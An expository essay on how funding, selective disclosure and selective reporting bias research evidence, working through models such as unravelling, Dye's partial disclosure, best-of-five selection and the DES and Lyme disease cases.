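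The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in *Accounting for uncertainty about investigator bias* (2009) that researchers make many design and analysis decisions they never write down, and that a reader can't detect the biasing ones without the data and the time to reanalyse them. Brody's summary, *COI vs. Investigator Bias* (2009), compares Greenland's reader to someone betting on which results are true, who does better with funding information than without it, even if everyone involved had the best intentions. But overreacting to that information can lead the reader to reject a true finding, which harms patients too. In passages that Health Care Renewal's *A New Perspective on Evaluating the Effects of Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2009) reproduces, Greenland, who has done industry-sponsored studies himself, adds that researchers often disclose only part of their industry income but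 hardly ever report a sponsor that didn't exist. A declared tie is therefore more informative than the absence of one.

Drazen's list of what to judge included the fairness of the reporting, and Brody replied that readers of a journal can't see this. In one case, he wrote, finding out what was misleading about a seven-page article could have meant going through 8,500 pages of data. Most readers of most trials therefore can't judge the study well enough to ignore the funder. Brody's reply doesn't refute the argument, though, because Drazen's advice would be right for a reader who had the data and the time to work through it.

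### The dispute at Cochrane

In 2013 the same disagreement came up at Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Cochrane has a tool for rating the risk of bias in each trial that a review includes. Reviewers rated the risk from six possible sources of bias, such as incomplete data, as low, high or unclear. The disagreement was over whether they should also have to mark a trial down for industry funding. Sterne argued against requiring this, first at a meeting in Quebec City and then in the Cochrane Library, where Lisa Bero, one of the critics of Conrad and Becker, argued for it.

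Sterne agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that Cochrane dealt with them badly. But skilled professionals usually run company trials, following detailed written procedures, and he saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. The problems came mainly from unreported outcomes, unreported studies and the choice of comparison. For the flu drug Tamiflu, he thought the bias was in the meta-analysis, the pooled estimate from all available trials, because it almost certainly lacked the negative ones. He thought it made little sense to call the published trials themselves biased. He wanted reviewers to assess the risk of missing results across the whole body of evidence, and to look for those results in protocols, trial registries and regulators' files.

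Bero replied that funding source fits the definition of a bias and that studies had already linked it to results. She also challenged the screening-off condition. Opponents of a funding item, she argued, assume that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias, measure each one perfectly and build it into the pooled estimate. If reviewers can't do all of this, funding still carries information after they have filled in the rest of the form. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a 2016 review of how people used and criticised the tool, includes a comment suggesting that industry can affect results in ways the tool's existing items don't fully capture.

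Sterne seems right about where the error lies. In the five-study example, the published study is accurate, and a reviewer who marked it down still wouldn't know how many results are missing or what they showed. But he also said that a company's commercial interest may be a reason to search particularly hard for unreported evidence. That in effect concedes Bero's point until the search is finished, because funding would be no reason to search harder if a reviewer could infer nothing from it about what might be missing.

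Cochrane kept funding out of its revised tool, RoB 2. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five things reviewers rate: the randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of outcomes and the selection of the reported result. Cochrane's handbook covers funding in a separate chapter, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, which discusses its effects on how researchers design, conduct and report trials. Methodologists have also worked on a separate instrument, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT), so that reviewers can examine conflicts of interest without treating them as a defect in a trial's methods. Some reviewers already make the two judgements separately. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery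 trials, rated each trial with RoB 2, recorded conflicts of interest, and then looked for a relation between funding and bias.

### Sound studies that distract

Even a complete record of every study would not show why researchers asked some questions and not others. Rothman and Evans acknowledge this difficulty and quote Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, who thought that companies get the results they want by asking the "right" questions rather than by fiddling the results, which would be too crude.

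Holman and Bruner's main example of funders favouring scientists with convenient methods is the testing of drugs for irregular heartbeat in the 1980s. Drug companies funded cardiologists who checked whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, and passed over those who wanted to count deaths. Measuring heartbeats took weeks rather than the years needed to measure survival, and the quicker method became standard even among scientists without industry money. When researchers later counted deaths in a large trial, they found that the drugs greatly increased them. The earlier papers made clear what had been measured, but a reader who judged them by the field's accepted methods was using a standard that company money had helped to set.

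Judging the study and ignoring the funder is hardest to defend when the study's methods are sound. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) examine companies that fund and publicise accurate research to draw attention away from their own products. Coca-Cola supported research on exercise and body weight, much of it by independent scientists, as evidence grew that sugary drinks contribute to obesity. Tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease. Historians who examined the sugar industry's funding found that it had backed mainstream scientists doing good work, with little sign that the money affected their results.

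In one of O'Connor and Freeborn's models, a true finding about exercise can lower a reasonable reader's confidence that sugary drinks are causing a rise in obesity. The reader considers two possible causes, sugary drinks and sedentary lifestyles. Obesity rises with probability 0.1 if neither is a cause, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.9 if both are. The reader starts with a credence of 0.6 that sugary drinks lead to obesity and, independently, 0.4 that sedentary lifestyles do.

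The reader then learns that obesity is rising. This was much more likely if soda is a cause (0.84) than if it isn't (0.38), so the odds that soda is a cause rise by a factor of 2.2, bringing the reader's credence to 0.77. The credence that sedentary lifestyles are a cause also rises, to 0.52. Coca-Cola's research then shows that sedentary lifestyles do lead to obesity. Given that, the probability that obesity would have risen is 0.9 if soda is also a cause and 0.8 if it isn't. Rising obesity is now only weak evidence about soda, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and the reader's credence that soda is a cause drops back to 0.63, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*.

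Every step is correct, and the exercise research is true. O'Connor and Freeborn answer the natural question, how accurate information can mislead, by pointing to what the reader hasn't received. The company supplies a great deal about exercise and nothing about soda. An invented addition to their model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is also good research on soda itself, with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of its being a cause:

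| What the reader knows | Credence that soda leads to obesity, without the soda research | With the soda research |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity is rising | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Obesity is rising, and sedentary lifestyles lead to it | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The exercise study makes little difference to a reader who has seen the soda research, but for a reader who hasn't, it cancels most of the evidence about soda that rising obesity had provided.

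A reader who distrusted Coca-Cola and ignored the exercise study would stay at 0.77. That is closer than 0.63 to the 0.93 that all the evidence supports, but still well short of it, and the reader would get there by disbelieving something true. They would still think it little better than even odds that sedentary lifestyles lead to obesity. A rule about funders also wouldn't help if the company had merely publicised exercise research that someone else had paid for.

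Screening off always concerns a particular claim. If the exercise study's record is complete, Coca-Cola's money shouldn't affect how much the study counts as evidence on whether exercise affects weight. The money is still relevant to how a reader should interpret having heard a lot about exercise and little about soda. A reader who notices that imbalance shouldn't discount the exercise result, but also shouldn't assume that the causes they have heard most about matter most. They should look for research on soda, or at least not treat its absence from the news as a sign that there is none.

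In another version of the model, the reader makes a different mistake. They learn that sedentary lifestyles have a stronger effect than they had thought, but keep the overall probability of rising obesity fixed at 0.836, so their estimate of the probability that soda alone would make obesity rise has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no definite answer without assumptions of this kind. But the exercise research gives no reason to hold the total fixed. If the reader let it rise to 0.884, the estimate for soda could stay at 0.8.

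Some decisions also don't depend on how much each cause is to blame for obesity. A government considering a soda tax needs to know how much obesity would fall if people drank less soda, and it could fall a good deal even if exercise matters more. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that the law could let Coca-Cola publicise research on sedentary lifestyles only if it also presents the evidence linking soda to diabetes. This rule would give the public the missing research without requiring anyone to discount the exercise studies.

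## The case for reading results in light of the source's strategy

If Coca-Cola had good news about soda, it would presumably publicise it, so when the company says a lot about exercise and nothing about soda, its silence is some evidence that it has no such news. Economists who study disclosure apply this reasoning to everything an interested source shows or leaves out. They think a rational reader works out what the source would have shown in each possible case, then treats what it did show, including nothing at all, as evidence about which case is real.

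This becomes a problem in game theory because the source anticipates the reader's reaction when deciding what to show, and the reader takes this into account. In an *equilibrium*, neither side would gain by changing its strategy while the other side's stays the same. In the five-study example, the sponsor's policy of publishing one favourable study was assumed. Here the policy has to be one the sponsor would still want to follow once readers understand it.

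### Why silence can reveal the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the best-known result of this kind in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a company sells a product of grade 1, 2, 3 or 4, where 4 is the best, and buyers think all four grades are equally likely. The company has a laboratory certificate stating the true grade, which it can publish or withhold but can't forge. It wants buyers to estimate the grade as high as possible.

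If no company published, buyers would estimate the average grade, 2.5, and a company with grade 4 would gain by publishing. Once buyers know that grade 4 companies publish, they assume that a silent company has grade 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so a company with grade 3 publishes as well. Buyers then assume that a silent company has grade 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so a company with grade 2 also publishes. Only grade 1 companies have nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers conclude that any company that stays silent has grade 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

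The result holds whether or not companies take turns, and whether or not the grades are equally likely. If companies of two or more grades stayed silent in an equilibrium, the buyers' estimate after silence would be an average of those grades, and so lower than the highest of them. A company with that highest grade would gain by publishing, which can't happen in an equilibrium. At most one grade therefore stays silent, and it must be grade 1, because if it were higher, a grade 1 company could stay silent too and be taken for the higher grade.

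Buyers who reason like this are making a *skeptical inference*, which means they treat whatever an informed source leaves out as unfavourable to it. This differs from blanket distrust because buyers believe a published certificate without any discount and are suspicious only of what the company doesn't publish. The company's stake in their opinion even helps them, because a company that didn't care what they thought would have no reason to publish anything.

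The same reasoning changes the result in the five-study example. Suppose readers know that the sponsor ran five studies and can publish as many as it likes. The number of favourable results now works like the product's grade. A sponsor with two favourable studies would publish both, to avoid looking like a sponsor with one. Readers who see only one should infer that the other four failed, and their credence that the drug works should fall from 0.5 to below 0.02. When the sponsor's policy was to publish a single study however many had succeeded, the same publication raised their credence to 0.55.

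### What the argument assumes

Unravelling depends on how buyers reason, which experimenters have tested separately, and on four other conditions. Buyers must be able to verify the evidence, know that the company has it, and know what the company wants them to believe. Publishing it must also cost the company little.

The condition about the company's wishes is easy to overlook. A company may want investors to think its profits are high, and workers negotiating over pay to think they are low. Someone who doesn't know which audience the company has in mind can't tell whether it is staying silent to hide a high figure or a low one.

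Costs can also stop the unravelling early. Suppose publishing a certificate costs the company as much as a drop of 1.2 grades in the buyers' estimate. A grade 2 company that publishes ends up with the equivalent of grade 0.8, so it would do better to keep quiet even if buyers assumed the worst and put it at grade 1. Buyers can then no longer infer from silence that a company is grade 1. The cost needn't be a fee. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the example of a drinks company that would reveal a secret recipe to its competitors by disclosing its ingredients.

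Evidence is often only partly verifiable. A certificate may show that a product passed a test without showing by how much, or how hard the company looked for problems first. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies a source that secretly chooses how much to find out. In the paper's main example, the reader starts with a credence of 0.25 in some claim, and the source can obtain a certificate whenever its evidence justifies a credence of at least 0.5. On seeing the certificate, the reader should raise their credence to exactly 0.5. If the reader raised it to 0.8, the source could secretly run a less thorough investigation that produced the certificate more often but justified less confidence when it did.

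This scepticism hurts the source. In Escudé's example, the source gains nothing if the reader's credence ends below 0.4, one unit if it ends between 0.4 and 0.8, and three units at 0.8 or above. If the reader could watch the investigation, the source would choose one that left the reader's credence at either 0 or 0.8, and would gain 0.94 units on average. Because it investigates in secret, it gains only 0.5. A second certificate, available only when the evidence justifies 0.9, would raise its average gain to 0.83, so an interested source can have good reason to want a stricter standard of proof for its own claims.

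### When the source may have nothing to report

The most important exception arises when buyers can't be sure that the company has the evidence. Kartik and colleagues credit the standard treatment of this case to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher. In Dye's set-up, the source may have no evidence, and it can't prove that it has none.

Return to the four grades, and suppose there is an even chance that the company never tested its product. Silence could now come from an untested company, whose product is average as far as anyone knows, or from one that is hiding a bad certificate. If companies with grades 1 and 2 hide theirs, the buyers' estimate after silence is

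(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17

where 0.5 is the chance that the company has no certificate and 0.25 the chance that it is hiding one. A grade 2 company would lose by publishing, since buyers put a silent company at 2.17. A grade 3 company still gains by it. The unravelling stops halfway, and the two worst grades shelter among the untested.

| Chance that the company has no certificate | Grades that stay silent | Buyers' estimate after silence |
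|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.17 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.45 |

Buyers should still lower their estimate when a company stays silent, but how much depends on how likely the company was to have a result to show. When untested products are rare, silence is strong evidence of a bad result. When nine companies in ten have no certificate, silence lowers the estimate only from 2.5 to 2.45. The inference is correct on average but unfair to particular companies. If there is an even chance that a company ran no test, an honest company that never ran one deserves an estimate of 2.5 but gets 2.17, the same as a company hiding the worst possible result.

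A public record of which tests took place, even without their results, prevents companies with unfavorable results from passing as companies that ran no tests. The FDA's files serve this purpose for antidepressant trials. Without such a record, readers have to estimate how likely the source is to have run tests. A large company that has sold a product for thirty years has probably studied it, so its silence is stronger evidence of unfavorable results than a new firm's.

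### Whether a rival source can do the reader's work

Courts and legislatures often hear from interested parties on both sides, in the hope that each will expose what the other conceals. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined when this works for verifiable evidence. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows both what the relevant facts could be and what each party wants, because skeptical inference can then draw all the relevant information from one party. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or when the decision maker is trying to promote the parties' own welfare. In other cases the decision maker needs both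 competition and skepticism.

The four grades show why opposed interests help. Suppose buyers are naive and keep their estimate at 2.5 whenever they see no certificate, but a rival who wants the estimate to be low also has a copy of the certificate. The company publishes if the grade is 3 or 4, and the rival publishes if it is 1 or 2, so buyers always learn the truth without inferring anything from silence. If the second source also sold the product, nobody would ever show buyers a grade of 1 or 2. If the rival had no copy, buyers would be no better off than with the company alone.

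Two sources seldom hold the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues analyse sources that each may or may not have a separate piece of evidence, as in Dye's set-up, and may face a cost for disclosing or concealing it. When there is no such cost, each source discloses exactly what it would have disclosed on its own, so the reader benefits from the second source's evidence but learns nothing extra from the first.

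Costs change this, and the direction depends on what is costly. Suppose a company must pay to publish and has a moderately good result. If it stays silent, the reader will think less of the product than the company does. But the company expects another source's evidence to raise the reader's opinion, on average, towards its own. Publishing is therefore worth less to the company when there is another source, even a rival, and the company is less likely to do it. The reader can lose more from this reduced disclosure than the second source adds, and would then be better off with only one source. Making disclosure cheaper for everyone can even leave the reader worse off, which can't happen with a single source if it and the reader settle on the most informative equilibrium.

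The effect reverses when concealment is penalised. In January 2015, for example, the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that hides a bad result thinks less of its product than the reader does. It expects evidence from other sources to lower the reader's opinion, so it gains less from hiding the result and discloses more. When there are several sources, a reader who can either subsidise disclosure or punish concealment therefore has a reason to prefer punishment. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* also concludes that more sources are not always better, because a decision maker may prefer to consult a single biased expert even when one with the opposite bias is available.

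### Three ways to bias a trial

Except in Escudé's example, the sources discussed so far choose only whether to show their evidence. Researchers also choose how to produce it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, compare three ways a researcher who wants a treatment approved could use private information to bias a trial, and examine how each affects a regulator who knows about the practice and corrects for it.

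In their model, the treatment has an effect of 0 or 1 in Milan and an effect of 0 or 1 in Copenhagen. The regulator cares about the average of the two effects. A patient's health without treatment is also 0 or 1. In their main illustration, 0 and 1 are equally likely in each case. The trial treats one patient, and the result is that patient's untreated health plus the effect in that city, so it is 0, 1 or 2. An honest researcher picks the city and the patient at random.

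In *selective sampling*, the researcher finds out the effect in one city beforehand, then holds the trial there if the effect is 1 and in the other city if it is 0. In *selective assignment*, the researcher finds out whether one patient would be healthy without treatment, then treats that patient if so and someone else if not. In *selective reporting*, the researcher treats one patient in each city and reports the better result. The table gives the regulator's corrected estimate of the average effect after each result, with the probability of that result in brackets.

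| What the researcher does | Result 0 | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an honest trial | 0.25 (25%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.75 (25%) |
| Chooses the city | 0 (12.5%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.67 (37.5%) |
| Chooses the patient | 0.25 (12.5%) | 0.375 (50%) | 0.75 (37.5%) |
| Reports the better of two results | 0 (6%) | 0.375 (50%) | 0.71 (44%) |

Suppose the regulator approves only treatments with an estimated effect of at least 0.7. After an honest trial, it approves a quarter of the time. If the researcher chooses the city, even the best result supports an estimate of only 0.67, so the regulator never approves and both sides lose. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The researcher would be better off if someone took away the power to choose, but can't just promise not to use it, because if the regulator believed the promise, the researcher would gain by breaking it.

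Selective reporting gets the researcher approval 44% of the time, but it halves the regulator's gain compared with an honest trial. The regulator's gain is how far the estimate exceeds 0.7 when it approves, averaged over all trials. Surprisingly, choosing the patient raises this gain by half compared with an honest trial.

A patient can reach the best result, a 2, only if the treatment works, even when the researcher picks a healthy patient. Picking a healthy patient raises the chance that a treatment that works locally produces a 2 from one half to three quarters, so bad luck is less likely to hide a real effect. If the researcher instead picks the city for its large effect, a 2 is weaker evidence about the effect in the other city.

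A lenient regulator would have the opposite preferences. If it rejected treatments only when the estimate fell below 0.2, an honest trial could not change its decision, because even the worst result leaves the estimate at 0.25. If the researcher chose the city, a result of 0 would show that the treatment fails in both places. When the researcher chooses the patient, the bad result that would lead a regulator with a bar of 0.3 to reject the treatment occurs half as often. Adding an untreated comparison patient does not improve an honest trial in this model, but with these even chances it completely removes the harm caused by choosing the patient.

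Di Tillio and colleagues describe the yes-or-no model as illustrative, and it does not justify tampering with trials, because the benefit goes to regulators who know what the researcher did. A regulator who requires an estimate of at least 0.45 and assumes the trial is honest would approve after a result of 1, having estimated 0.5 when the correct estimate was 0.375. Tampering also happens in practice, and they cite evidence that researchers held sealed envelopes up to the light to find out which treatment the next patient would get, and that reported effects were 40% larger in trials that hid the assignments badly. On the choice of site, they cite 111 trials of energy-saving programmes in the United States, where the early trials tended to take place at sites with large effects.

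They also argue that experimenters first adopted random assignment partly out of distrust for each other. In a text published in 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who practised bloodletting to divide several hundred sick people by casting lots, treat half each, and count the funerals, with each side staking 300 florins. Both sides wanted the healthier patients, so neither could object to dividing them by lot.

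### The best of five results

Most studies report a number, such as the size of an effect, which tells a reader more than whether the study succeeded or failed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) models a source that takes several measurements, each equal to the true effect plus a random error, and shows the reader only the highest. The paper finds that a reader who knows how many measurements there were can learn more from the highest one than from one taken at random.

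Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If the source takes five measurements, the highest of the five errors averages 1.16, so the reported result overstates the true effect by 1.16 on average. But the highest error varies less than a single error does, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. The reader can therefore use

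estimate = reported result − 1.16

and get a figure that is right on average and closer to the truth, as a rule, than one unselected measurement would be. A known inflation does no harm, since the reader can subtract it. Only the remaining spread matters.

The spread shrinks because large errors quickly become rare in a bell curve. A single error may well be negative, but the highest of five is usually between 0.5 and 1.8. The reader can still learn something from the four hidden measurements, because each must have been lower than the one reported.

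To see how much this helps, suppose the true effect is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the reader has to say which. They choose 1 if their estimate is above 0.5.

| What the reader uses | Average inflation | Standard deviation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result chosen in advance | 0 | 1 | 31% |
| The best of five, at face value | 1.16 | 0.67 | 42% |
| The best of five, minus 1.16 | 0 | 0.67 | 23% |
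| The average of all five | 0 | 0.45 | 13% |

The selected result is worse than a random one for a reader who takes it at face value, but better for a reader who corrects for the selection. Seeing all five results is better still, so the finding doesn't justify hiding data the source could have shown. But a reader who will see only one result may prefer the source's best one, as long as they know how many the source chose from.

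The limit on how much the source shows is essential here. In the 2020 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues note that if the source may show as many results as it likes, unravelling leads it to reveal everything. Their model suits situations where readers have little time or space, such as their example of an exam in which students choose which questions to answer. For a pass-or-fail exam with normally distributed errors, marking the best two answers out of five gives better decisions than marking three at random.

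### When selection destroys information

The effect of selection depends on how the errors are distributed. Large errors in the source's favour thin out much more slowly under an exponential distribution than under a normal one. If a single random result has exponential errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five has a standard deviation of about 1.21. The reader can subtract the average inflation, but the estimate is less reliable than one random result would have been. Under the Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two, selection shifts every result upwards by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. An earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017) points out that selection preserves the feature of the distribution that determines whether selection helps or harms the reader. An analyst can therefore check published data for this feature without knowing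 whether anyone selected them.

The five-study example leads to the opposite conclusion from the normal example because its results can only be favourable or unfavourable. With numerical results, the best of five from a good drug tends to be higher than the best of five from a useless one, so it still helps the reader tell them apart. When results are yes-or-no, the best of five is usually favourable whether or not the drug works. A reader who starts with a 0.5 probability that the drug works, and has to decide whether it does, will be wrong 25% of the time after seeing one study chosen in advance, 42% if the sponsor publishes one favourable study out of five, and 11% after seeing all five.

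A ceiling on results doesn't always make selection harmful. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a demanding regulator gained when the researcher chose the patient because an ineffective treatment could never reach the top result, whereas a useless drug can reach it in the five-study example.

Even here, some readers gain from the selection. Suppose a doctor already prescribes the drug and would stop only if their credence fell below 0.1. One unfavourable study, chosen in advance, would lower it from 0.5 to 0.22, so they would keep prescribing the drug. But if a sponsor is known to have run five studies and publishes none of them, the doctor's credence falls to about 0.002 and they stop. Since selection makes good news weaker evidence and bad news stronger evidence, its value depends on which kind could change the reader's decision.

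### When the reader doesn't know the number of results

All these corrections use the number of results the source chose from, which readers often don't know. Suppose the errors are normal again, and the reader thinks it equally likely that the source took one measurement or five. The right amount to subtract is 0 for one measurement and 1.16 for five. If the reader subtracts the average, 0.58, the estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 1.03, slightly worse than for a single honest measurement, so uncertainty about the number has cancelled the whole benefit of selection. If the alternatives are one measurement and twenty, the standard deviation rises to 1.23, although a reader who knew there had been twenty could have reduced it to 0.53.

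Readers who don't suspect selection may not be harmed by a small amount of it. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if the errors are symmetric and the reader starts out indifferent between the two decisions, an unsuspecting reader who sees the best of two results is wrong exactly as often as one who sees a single random result. In the example above, both are wrong 31% of the time, because the extra false alarms caused by selection equal the missed effects it prevents. With the best of five results, the extra false alarms outnumber the missed effects prevented, and the error rate rises to 42%.

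A reader can sometimes infer how many measurements a source took from its incentives. If each further measurement costs the source little and a higher result would be worth a lot, the reader should assume that it took many. The source then has to take many just to meet that expectation. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a source that pays for each measurement, shows only the best one and keeps the number secret. A rational reader's credence has to average out at its starting value, so the source gains nothing on average from taking so many. It still spends a substantial amount in total, even when each measurement is very cheap. It would spend far less if the reader could see how many it took.

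A source that already knows the truth may let it determine how many attempts to make. A company that knows its product is poor may make more attempts to get one impressive result than a company with a good product, which needs fewer. Lauermann and Wolinsky find that this can make the best result less informative than it would be with a fixed number of attempts, especially when a poor product can produce impressive results fairly easily. If a company with a good product would search longer, the best result is more informative instead. A reader who assumes the same number of attempts in both cases would misjudge how informative the result is.

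With a registry that lists every study before it begins, the reader would know how many studies the source had run, even if it never published the other results. In the case where the reader was unsure whether the source had taken one measurement or five, learning that it had taken five would cut the standard deviation from 1.03 to 0.67. If the source were also free to publish the rest, the reader could ask why it hadn't.

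## The case for learning from experience which sources to trust

Most readers have no registry to consult, so they don't know how many studies a source ran or what it does with the unfavourable ones. Often they have only its reports to go on. Some philosophers, economists and psychologists therefore treat a source's reliability as an unknown that the reader has to estimate along with the facts. Each report then changes the reader's credences about both the claim and the source.

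### What a report reveals about its source

To extend the five-study example, suppose a reader thinks a source is equally likely to be honest or selective. An honest source runs one study and always reports it, while a selective source runs five and publishes one favourable study if it has any. The reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works.

A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.59, as it did when the reader was unsure whether the sponsor had run one study or five, and it raises the reader's credence in the drug to 0.61. The same report also lowers the reader's credence that the source is honest from 0.5 to 0.38, because an honest source would produce a favourable report only 55% of the time, against 92% for a selective one.

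An unfavourable report can come only from an honest source, so it keeps its full likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7 and lowers the reader's credence in the drug to 0.22. The reader also becomes certain that the source is honest, and should therefore give its next favourable report, on some other drug, the full ratio of 2.67.

A source that never has bad news gradually loses its credibility. Suppose it reports on one new drug after another, each with an even chance of working, and every report is favourable:

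| Favourable reports so far | Credence that the source is honest | Likelihood ratio of the next favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.24 |

A result that hurts the source reporting it, known as evidence against interest, needs no discount here because a selective source would never have published it. The result can still be wrong, since an honest study of a good drug fails one time in five. If a rule forced the selective source to publish something, that source would report a failure only if all five studies had failed, so an unfavourable report would be stronger evidence than it looks. The likelihood ratio would be 0.23 instead of 0.29, though the reader could be only 84% sure that the source was honest.

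Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, apply the same reasoning to newspapers: a Republican paper's endorsement of a Democrat should count for more than a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a progressive. Lukewarm support can also count against a claim. One source in their experiments is a panel of five experts who choose between a blue policy and a green one. Each expert backs blue with probability 0.9 if blue is better and 0.5 if green is better. If only three of the five back blue, the odds are more than 4 to 1 that green is better, because blue would nearly always get four or five votes if it were better.

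Readers can use evidence against interest only if they know which conclusion the source would prefer. A source that knows readers trust it more after it reports bad news can also exploit this. A company might publish the failure of a minor product so that readers fully trust its next report on a major one. Bad news is better evidence of honesty when publishing it hurts the source at least as much as the extra trust would help it.

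### A company that never changes its position

By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to support the use of DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages, and the largest found that DES increased them. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year for it in the 1960s, and the FDA didn't conclude until 1971 that pregnant women should avoid it. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, put most of the blame on the manufacturers' marketing. For example, over half of busy doctors consulted a free reference book every day whose entries came from the manufacturers. Until 1969, the book recommended DES for threatened miscarriages without mentioning the contrary trials.

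As in the simulations with a propagandist, doctors in Holman and Bruner's model prescribe the treatment that looks better and share their results. Here they don't know either drug's success rate, and they all also receive results from a drug company, which they give the same weight as their own. The company tests only its own product, drug B, and never changes its position, whatever the evidence. Unlike the propagandist of Weatherall and colleagues, which selected among genuine results, the company skews the results themselves, so that on average they exceed B's true success rate by a fixed amount.

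Suppose drug A works 51% of the time, drug B works 50% of the time, and the company's bias adds 3 percentage points to its results for B. Even if every doctor starts out correctly believing that A is better, they can't all keep prescribing it. While they do, only the company is testing B, so the evidence on B drifts towards 53%, and sooner or later a doctor switches. That doctor's patients then provide unbiased results. If three doctors each test B on as many patients as the company does, the new results average 50.75% and A looks better again. But once the doctors go back to A, the company is again the only one testing B.

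More communication between doctors helped in Holman and Bruner's simulations. Over the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds, six doctors arranged in a wheel, with one at the hub, prescribed the better drug 42% of the time. When all six shared results with one another, they prescribed it 63% of the time, because fewer of them had to keep testing drug B to correct the company's claims. Zollman found the opposite effect of communication in communities without a biased member.

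This remedy requires some doctors to keep giving patients the worse drug, and it fails if the bias is large. If the company adds 8 points, more than seven doctors would have to test B at the same time to outweigh the bias. In the simulations with this bias and fixed connections, doctors almost never came to prescribe A.

Holman and Bruner's other remedy lets doctors choose whom to trust. Each doctor checks how improbable a reported result would be if their own current beliefs about the drug were correct. The doctor trusts the source more if the result falls within the usual limits of chance and less if it doesn't, then weights each source by its share of their total trust. With the 8-point bias, this change raised the use of the better drug from almost nothing to 80%.

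Ignoring improbable data works best when both the study and the bias are large. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that B works half the time, and the company reports 58%. In a study of 50 patients, that is only about 1.1 standard deviations from what the doctor expects, within the usual limit of about 2. In a study of 500, it is 3.6 standard deviations away, and the doctor will notice. But a bias of 3 points would usually escape notice even with 500 patients. The rule therefore limits how much a company can exaggerate but doesn't stop it from exaggerating.

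The rule also has a weakness that larger studies don't remove. Doctors judge the company's results by their own beliefs, which the company has helped to form. In some runs, a minority of doctors kept listening to the company because they already believed its claims, and its results no longer looked unusual to them. An honest colleague who discovered something surprising would also lose the doctors' trust.

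Holman and Bruner still think a rule of this kind may be better than giving all equally well-designed trials the same weight, whoever ran them. Their simulations support this for communities where most members test the drugs themselves and report honestly. Each doctor's beliefs then depend partly on evidence the company didn't influence.

### Trusting people who agree

The same habit can do harm when no biased company is involved. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes the long dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Most doctors think a short course of antibiotics cures it, and cite randomised trials in which longer courses brought no benefit. A minority believe the infection can persist, and cite studies in which animals still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same papers, but each gives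 the other's evidence little weight. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry interests have swayed leading researchers on the other side.

O'Connor and Weatherall adapted the model with two treatments, A and B, to study this kind of mistrust. Everyone in their version is honest, shares all their results and wants the truth. But each scientist is less sure that a reported result really occurred if it comes from someone with different beliefs. They update by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence:

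new credence = *t* × (credence if the result occurred) + (1 − *t*) × (credence if it didn't)

Here *t* is the scientist's confidence that the result occurred. It depends on the reporter:

*t* = 1 − *m* × *d* × (1 − *p*), or 0 if this is negative

*d* is the difference between the two people's credences, *p* is the probability the scientist gave such a result beforehand, and *m* sets how strongly disagreement causes mistrust. When *m* × *d* equals 1, *t* equals *p*, and the report changes nothing. If the disagreement is any larger, the scientist moves away from what the report supports. In another version of the model, the scientist ignores the report instead.

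Suppose *m* is 2 and, as before, B's success rate is either 55% or 45%. A sceptic with a credence of 0.2 that B is better hears that B worked for seven patients out of ten. With full trust, the sceptic's credence would rise to 0.36. It rises only to 0.23 if the report comes from someone with a credence of 0.6, and falls to 0.18 if it comes from someone with a credence of 0.9. Only people who favour B test it, so the people best able to correct the sceptic are also the ones the sceptic distrusts most.

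This can make the split permanent. Once B's supporters are nearly certain, their evidence can no longer raise the credence of anyone below 0.5, and those people don't test B themselves. But in the original model, everyone eventually agrees, though sometimes on the wrong treatment.

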